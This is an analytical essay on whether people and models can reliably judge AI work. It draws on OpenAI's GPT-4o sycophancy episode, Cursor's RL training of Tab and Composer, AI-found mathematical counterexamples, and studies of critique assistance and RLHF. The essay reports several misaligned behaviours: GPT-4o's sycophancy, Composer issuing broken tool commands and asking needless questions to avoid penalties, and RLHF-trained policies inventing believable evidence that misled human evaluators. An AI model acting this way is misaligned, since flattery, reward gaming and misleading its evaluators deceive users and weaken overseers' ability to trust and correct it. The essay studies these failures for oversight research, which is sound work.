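OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

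This can happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. With equal weights, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and training favors it. OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. It called its explanation an early assessment. Because several things changed at once, the user ratings may not have been the only cause.

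OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good but missed the problem, because none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it largely measured what the new reward already did, which was whether users liked the responses. The most independent evidence came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. It later called that decision wrong and said it would let such concerns block future releases.

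A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply when they read it, but people who ask for advice also want it to turn out well, which they can't yet know. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* notes that one default personality can't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It also says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. More ratings of the same kind would only have measured immediate approval more precisely. Staff made the correction after watching how the model behaved following its release and deciding that the ratings were misleading.

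### Acceptances and rejections at Cursor

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company retrains the model on these reactions. A simplified version of their reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

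0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

Cursor trains Tab directly on users' reactions, with no separate model that learns to predict them, so this is not reward modeling. One reason for having a reward model in 2018 was that people could not react to everything an agent did. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and its users react to suggestions as they work. Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. In this respect Tab is closer to the original loop than InstructGPT was, because the users themselves give the feedback and are reacting to the latest policy.

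The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed far fewer. That is close to what users wanted. Programmers often know what edit they are about to make and can quickly check a short suggestion against it, whereas someone asking ChatGPT for advice has no such answer in mind. But users accept suggestions before running the code, so a plausible suggestion with a hidden bug earns the same reward as a sound one. Jackson and colleagues report acceptance rates but not whether the accepted code worked.

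Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. They tracked whether the agent's edits stayed in the user's code, which is a better sign of quality than immediate acceptance because the user has had time to find faults. In a live comparison, this measure improved by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

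Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the feedback. The training system discarded examples containing an invalid tool command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. A reward of zero for doing nothing had usefully taught Tab when to stay silent, but a similar loophole let Composer avoid difficult work.

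Jackson and his coauthors argue that real users make it harder for reward hacking to succeed, because optimizing a reward that truly captures what users want must produce a better model. That condition is hard to meet. They noticed that the agent was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code, and then changed the reward themselves. Live users supplied new evidence, but the developers still had to recognize that the reward did not reflect it accurately.

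They expect agents to work unattended for longer, with users returning only every few hours. Users will then give feedback less often, but they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That could bring the feedback closer to what the user wanted, if the user can tell whether several hours of unseen work is good.

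## Whether people can check work they could not produce

The second assumption, as Leike and colleagues stated it, is that a person can judge an outcome. Its best recent support comes from mathematics, where AI systems have answered questions that had been open for decades and people have then checked the answers. Evidence from more ordinary work is less favorable, though most of it is from experiments with older models.

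### A counterexample in three lines

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers, such as (x, y, z), and return another list whose entries are polynomials in the original numbers. A map's Jacobian determinant, a combination of its partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends any two points that are close enough together to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it sends any two points to different places, however far apart they are.

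The question had been open since 1939, as the mathematician Shuhong Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came out of work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The map has three parts:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

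Checking it takes two steps. The first is to compute the nine partial derivatives, combine them into the determinant, and confirm that every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. This takes some patience by hand, or a moment with a computer algebra program.

The second step is to find different points that the map sends to the same point. Let x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first part of the map gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map also sends (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A map that sends three points to one has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged makes it false in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

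The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. Finding the map was much harder. Its highest-degree part has degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, with more than a thousand coefficients that all had to vanish. The map has far fewer coefficients to adjust, and Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

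A reader can also complete the check without understanding why the map works. Tao spends most of his post trying to explain why, and at one crucial step he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Someone who only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true could have stopped after the arithmetic. The analogy with P and NP describes this situation, and the second assumption holds here about as well as it could.

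### A proof that needed specialists

Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved another famous conjecture, and checking that result was harder. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that points on a suitable square grid give slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model proved that this bound fails for some ε.

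To check this result, a reader has to follow the proof through a good deal of algebraic number theory, because nobody can confirm it by drawing the points and counting. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version of the proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With ε that small, n^(1+ε) reaches twice n only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

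The nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* differed in how thoroughly they could check the proof. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced it was correct. Timothy Gowers, one of the best-known mathematicians in the world, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. For a result like this, "the user" who finds evaluation easy is one of a small group of specialists, and everyone else relies on their word.

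Length also mattered. The group's version takes a few pages for a reader with a graduate course or two in the subject, and Victor Wang thought this had made verification relatively smooth. He suspected that people would have been less willing to put in the time if the proof had been somewhat longer. The version was short partly because people had checked the model's proof. Will Sawin, for example, noticed after reading it that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many.

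The group disagreed about how large the gap between finding and checking was. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had set out to find one a month earlier and had spent as much time on it as they later spent reading and thinking about the model's proof. On this view, the hard part was knowing that the search was worthwhile. Thomas Bloom said that a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a statement that Erdős believed, expect something from generalizing Erdős's grid, and know the right part of number theory.

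Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests a larger gap. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields and failed. He had thought of the type of construction that eventually worked, but was intimidated by the many ways to set it up. He warned that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. His first hint for this problem was to look for a counterexample, a choice between two options that most experts would have got wrong. The second was to generalize the best known construction, and the third, which Sawin supplied, was to try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that even the full list would be fairly short. A finished proof contains all its hints, which is one reason it is easier to read than to find. But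 if Gowers is right, this proof was difficult because it required a few good choices that experts were unlikely to make, and an expert who happened to make them would have had much less left to do.

Wood also pointed out that the case leaves out the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. A proof that reaches nine distinguished readers has already passed some scrutiny, and these readers had good reason to give it their attention. She wrote that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she did not think mathematicians were prepared enough for this.

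### What a proof checker adds

A formal proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, largely prevents a persuasive style from hiding an error in a proof. The program accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Someone first has to write the proof in the checker's language, including the steps that a human reader would fill in. After that, nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid, but people still have to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

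Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified Alpöge's map in Isabelle within about a day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), and others had already published versions in Lean. Formal verification added little certainty here because anyone could check the result with some algebra. It would add much more for a long proof, whose acceptance would no longer depend on whether enough specialists were willing to read it.

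Proof checkers strengthen the case that people can safely use mathematics they could not have produced. They are weaker evidence for the second assumption as the 2018 proposal uses it, because work that a program can check doesn't need a learned reward model. The proposal needs the assumption to hold for tasks like summarizing a report or advising a customer, where success can't be stated as a theorem.

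### Helping people find flaws

OpenAI ran one of the first large tests on a task of this kind. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to critique such summaries. In one example, a model summarized the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game setting, which a reader can tell only from the king's name, "Minecraft Steve".

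In the main experiment, labelers had to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Labelers had no time limit but were instructed to read only as much of the text as they needed. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, either honestly or with a planted flaw that was hard to detect.

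Labelers with help found about 50 percent more flaws. They criticized 54 percent of the model's own summaries when working alone and 78 percent with help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor faults, especially omissions, but the labelers also found more serious errors.

Labelers might accept complaints that sound right but aren't, so more critiques are not necessarily an improvement. Saunders and colleagues tested for this with the planted flaws, since the people who had planted them knew the correct answer. Labelers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73 percent of the unassisted critiques valid and 71 percent of the assisted ones, so help did not noticeably make the critiques less accurate. With help,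 valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that mistaken ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

The increase from 27 to 45 percent is good evidence that people can judge better with an AI assistant than alone, which is the basic idea of recursive reward modeling. But even with help, labelers missed more than half of the flaws that someone had meant to hide in the summaries, though they could read the original texts. In 2024 OpenAI applied the same idea to bugs in code with a model called CriticGPT, which can also report bugs that don't exist.

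### What a model can tell but not explain

An assistant is most useful if it points out every flaw it can detect. To test whether models do this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generation (writing an answer), discrimination (detecting whether an answer contains a flaw), and critique (describing the flaw).

If a model discriminates better than it generates, it can improve its output by discarding answers it recognizes as bad. If it critiques better than it generates, a person can use its critiques to catch its mistakes. The gap between discriminating and critiquing matters most for human oversight. Suppose the model had given a high probability that the summary of the king's story was flawed, but could only criticize its style. The user would know something was wrong but would still have to read the story to find out what. A good critic should also be unable to write a convincing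 critique of a sound answer.

The comparison is fair because a single model learned all three tasks together, so any mistake it could recognize when discriminating should also have been available to it when writing a critique.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticize. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend with model size of critiques catching up with the models' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. They concluded that even large models probably had relevant knowledge they did not express. This result was the basis for Leike's 2022 remark that the gap was small but not shrinking.

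Saunders and colleagues also tried artificial tasks in which a program could check every critique. In one, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to identify a wrong digit and correct it. If the model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, the critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. Checking this takes less work than redoing the sum. The trends on these tasks were less consistent, and the team saw no strong reason to think that the improvement with model size was a fundamental law.

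They had trained their models to imitate human examples, and they did not know whether the favorable trend would hold if they used reinforcement learning to train both the model that answers and the model that criticizes. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because reward modeling depends on reinforcement learning.

### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's work. They trained a model with ordinary RLHF methods on tasks with known answers, and asked people to judge its work before and after training.

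One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and to argue for the choice. Panels of three to five people without time limits had established the correct answers. The other task was to write a short program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests. There were 34 tests per program on average. The policies were small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters each.

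For the questions, the team tried two learned reward models. The task-specific one was trained on judgments from people who assessed answers and arguments for such questions with no time limit. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For programming, the team had too little human data to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the set. It chose this rule because people in a pilot study had judged programs largely by running two or three simple tests. The rule agreed with human judges nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

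The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with experience in Python. The readers had three minutes for each question and could look at the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

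| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained policies' work more often in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions the policy failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged which of two options was correct 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

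The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the extra errors did not come from carelessness. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, which means the effect was not limited to a few gullible people.

Before RLHF, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often cited irrelevant evidence, or began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and their made-up evidence was believable. The policy's incorrect programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on running tests, and some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained policy's program, which passed 27 percent of the full set of tests, but rejected the original policy's program,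 which passed 58 percent.

The time limit weakens these results as evidence against the second assumption. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators with three minutes could not have read all of it. The people who set the answer key had unlimited time, and the experiment depends on the assumption that they could judge correctly. The results therefore show that evaluation can fail when people have much less time than the task needs. That condition is still realistic, since people who judge thousands of answers for a living, or rate one with a click while using a chatbot, work quickly.

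Giving judges more time may not be enough either. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and training against it still produced the largest rise in wrong judgments. The reward model itself may be part of the problem, since it could have learned to reward well-made arguments even from mostly sound judgments. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a policy on true correctness, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the policy became misleading because answers that only looked right could also earn reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

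They also tested whether a simple classifier could detect the problem from the policy's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the policies from ordinary RLHF, although the same technique had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

Saunders and colleagues improved the judge and did not change the producer, while Wen and colleagues trained the producer and gave the judge no assistance. Reward modeling with assistance would do both, and the outcome depends on whether the judge or the producer improves faster. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping evaluators has not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues did.

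The 18-point gain from assistance and the 24-point rise in wrong approvals come from studies of 2022 and 2024 models. Neither is a good estimate for today, because newer models write better critiques and also make mistakes that are harder to see. The underlying problem persists. In 2025 OpenAI's test users liked the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and in 2026 Wood warned mathematicians about proofs that are convincing but incorrect.

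### When production becomes cheap

The 2018 argument concerns how much effort it takes to judge a single outcome compared with producing it. Leike's example was a machine learning paper that takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review. If AI tools cut the writing to 10 hours per paper and people still spend 1,000 hours writing, they produce 100 papers, which take 1,200 hours to review. Reviewing then takes more time in total than writing, even though each paper is as easy to judge as before.

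Something like this has begun at arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards, which is much less work than a full review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announces a new arXiv policy, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

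On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. Nobody had planned that limit, but it kept moderators from being overwhelmed. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out new rules and improves its moderation tools.

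Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media (Gault, 2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers, including good ones, could wait days or weeks. arXiv was also receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more single studies split into several papers.

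Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Conferences are under similar pressure. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected some papers in a cull that scholars called arbitrary, Times Higher Education reported in *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026). The organizers blamed an influx of poorly written AI-generated work.

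A higher share of weak submissions also makes each acceptance less trustworthy, even if the judges stay as accurate as before. If a reviewer accepts 90 percent of good papers and 5 percent of bad ones, and half of all submissions are good, about 95 percent of the accepted papers are good. If only one submission in a hundred is good, the same reviewer accepts about five bad papers for every good one. Leike hopes that people could reject most AI-written alignment proposals and generate more, but every additional bad proposal is another chance for the reviewer to accept one by mistake, so the reviewer's error rate has to fall as the number of proposals grows.

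Judges who are short of time look for signs that are quick to check. CERN Courier (2026) describes an arXiv rule that suspends authors for a year if a paper contains unmistakable traces of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Confirming that a reference is fake takes a minute and doesn't require judging the science. But the rule only detects carelessness, so an author or AI system that checks its references can still submit a paper with just as little substance.

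Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap sizes the scientific record to "human bandwidth" instead of to the amount of science people are doing. She notes that even rejected submissions count toward an author's limit of two. Avasthi and arXiv agree, however, that human attention now limits how much work can enter the record.

Reward modeling lets people judge only a sample of the work during training. But someone who has to rely on a particular proof, program or drug design still needs a person or a machine to examine it.

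## Whether models judge better than they produce

Language models now do much of the judging that the 2018 proposal assigned to the user. When a model supervises itself or a closely related model, training depends on the supervisor being better at judging answers than at writing them, a difference called the generation-verification gap.

The gap differs from the second assumption, which compares a user's effort in judging with the work of producing. The gap compares two abilities of one model, and either can hold without the other. Anyone who knows some calculus can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, however well Claude Fable tells good counterexamples from bad ones. Conversely, a model might reliably pick the safest of its ten drug designs even if no person could tell whether it had. Training on its choices would then improve the drugs, but the user could not verify the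 improvement.

### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap that often go by the same name. A factual gap is between recognizing and recalling. Someone may be unable to name a country's capital but still pick it from a list. A computational gap is between checking and searching, as with the Hamiltonian cycles in the 2018 paper. An aesthetic gap concerns taste. Many readers can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant, but few could write it or explain why it is brilliant. Researchers can test a model against correct answers for facts and computations but not for taste, and they can trace an ability to particular training texts only for facts.

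To study the factual gap, the researchers invented 150 facts, so that no earlier training data could have contained them. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The facts covered six areas, such as politics and medicine, with 25 facts in each, and every fact was stated in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After every pass through the data, they tested whether each model could name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

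The models learned to recognize facts before they could recall them. For a while, a model could judge statements about the cure well above chance but could almost never name it. More training usually closed the gap, but it never closed for the smallest Phi-4 model. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and then leveled off.

The researchers also changed some answers by rewriting every training sentence to name a different drug as the cure. The models switched to naming the new drug but still confirmed the old one as well. The new sentences didn't rule out the old answer, and real updates seldom do either. A model used as a judge could therefore keep rewarding outdated medical advice that it would no longer give itself.

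Commercial models show a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models were good at both recalling facts and judging stated answers when the web covers the facts thoroughly, and poor at both for the most obscure facts. For facts in between, they judged answers better than they recalled them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time.

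| The model accepts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both scores | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither score | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The model settles the dispute 73 percent of the time, and when it does, it is right in 97 percent of cases. Comparing these figures directly with recall, which gets the score right half the time, overstates the advantage of recognition, because someone who guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores. The model's average accuracy of 84 percent is 68 percent of the way from guessing to perfection, compared with about 50 percent for recall. On this scale the gap is about 18 points instead of 34.

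The size of the gap also depends on the wrong answers in the test. It is easier to reject "banana" as the capital of France than to reject London. During training, a judge may face harder cases than either, because the wrong answers come from a policy that assigned them relatively high probability.

More reasoning did not noticeably improve recall or overall accuracy in judging. Smaller models distilled from larger ones had a wider gap, and they kept more of the ability to accept true statements than to reject false ones. A developer who uses a small judge to save money may therefore find that it accepts too many false statements.

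### When many answers are right

Producing a correct answer can be easier than judging one when a question has many correct answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, define evaluation as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of correct answers. A model can produce a correct response by finding just one member of that set, but to judge, it must classify any response it is given, and for most questions nobody can list the whole set.

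For example, suppose the question asks for a prime number below 10,000. A model that knows only that 7 is prime can answer correctly every time. But a judge that knew all 25 primes below 100 and nothing about larger numbers would recognize only 2 percent of the 1,229 correct answers, and would have to guess whether a number such as 9,797 is prime.

Now suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 9,797. The only answer is 97 and 101. Someone who divides by each prime in turn finds it on the 25th attempt, while checking it takes one multiplication. Judging is easier here because there is a single answer and a quick test for it.

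The producer has the advantage in the prime-number example because it can choose an easy case. The same freedom made Wentworth's halting program trivial to write. The judge could avoid accepting wrong answers by rejecting every number it doesn't recognize, but a policy trained against such a judge would learn to repeat the few answers it accepts.

An experiment on competition mathematics shows how much a judge can gain from seeing the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had several models grade the answers of a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each grader's agreement with a rule-based checker on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged the answers unaided and 0.98 when it only had to compare them with the correct one. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the correct answer.

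A reference answer is less useful when correct answers can look very different. If the task is to draw a graph that contains a cycle, looking for a cycle is simpler than comparing the drawing with one correct graph, because the comparison is hard and a correct drawing need not match.

Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how well models recognize correct answers. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83 percent accuracy on a benchmark with two options per question, and 41 percent on another with ten, where guessing would give 10 percent. Wrong options often differ from right ones in ways unrelated to the question. A model can therefore do better at choosing an answer than at writing one without being a better judge of the subject.

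### Training a writer on its own verdicts

Fiction has many good answers and no reference to compare them with. To test whether models can still judge it, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had models pick the best of several stories they had written for the same prompt. The paper defines the gap as the average quality of the chosen story minus the average quality of a single attempt.

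Even a weak judge has a positive gap by this definition. Given one story of quality 0.4 and another of 0.6, a judge that picks the better one 55 percent of the time gets an average quality of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for picking at random. A positive gap means that the model's verdicts contain information that training could use, but it does not mean that the model is a good critic.

GPT-5.2 judged the quality of the stories. It preferred the chosen stories to single attempts even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

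Motwani and colleagues then trained the smaller model on its own judgments. A frozen copy of the model compares every pair of stories written for a prompt, using one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, training adds a new criterion, which receives half of the total weight while the earlier ones split the other half equally. The changing target gives the policy less time to learn tricks that earn high scores from the judge on any one criterion. When they trained on a fixed rubric instead, the reward climbed steadily but the stories did not consistently improve.

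People preferred the new model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. On one fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the new model won 73.9 percent of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5 percent. On another benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3, compared with 77.0 for the original model. The new method also improved answers to health questions.

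This is good evidence that a model's own judgment can improve its writing, and the improvement continued for more than 1,000 steps. But the model was small, and outside readers could confirm the result by reading short stories. The result doesn't show whether self-judgment also works on tasks where nobody else can confirm the improvement.

### Choosing between research proposals

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2024) found the opposite of a generation-verification gap in earlier models, which could create outputs they did not necessarily understand. Newer models judge facts better than they recall them, as GPT 5.4 does with basketball scores. But they can still write research proposals they cannot judge reliably, and research is the task Leike most wants people and models to be able to evaluate.

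*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who were not part of that researcher's discussion favored the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time.

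The 19 models tested did much worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, and the worst did so 41 percent of the time. Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals, did no better than random guessing might have. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two other newer models scored near chance.

A benchmark of 92 pairs is too small to detect small differences between models. A model that guesses will score 50 percent on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 percentage points, so about 95 percent of guessing models would score between 40 and 60 percent. Fable 5 chose correctly on about 55 pairs. A single guesser would do that well about 4 percent of the time, but the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. Only a score below about 40 percent would suggest that a model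 does worse than guessing. The rerun is therefore better evidence that newer models have not improved than that any of them has become worse.

The difference between Fable 5 and people is clearer but still uncertain. The human estimate comes from 85 pairs. If every pair were independent, the 17-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. But the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. If this overlap halves the effective sample, the margin grows to 19 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

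Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall score come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 right. This bias may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgment because it is so specific.

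The 77 percent figure overstates how reliable the human judgments were. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on 53 percent of pairs. That is 6 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with about a third for the NeurIPS committees, who were judging finished papers. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher was strongly confident afterward. The 77 percent therefore describes unusually clear cases. This is as worrying for the second assumption as the models' scores, because a reward model can learn little from experts who agree barely more often than chance.

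A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had a fair chance. Researchers had 90 minutes to assess about 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is about ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and apparently could not search the web. The labels also record what researchers expected of each proposal, which may differ from the experiment's actual results.

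### Research with a score

Models do much better when an experiment returns a number. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Sherburn supplied the problems, so the test did not measure how well models decide which problems are worth working on.

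The same contrast appears within alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time. They then saw what share of the gap to a perfect score each method had closed on each benchmark. Moving from 60 to 80 percent, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve the score on every benchmark.

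For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they also appeared in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation.

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for the same benchmarks and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Another 30 runs, each starting from one of the human ideas, did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

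Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck in the scoring. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, which made the human result easy to beat. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

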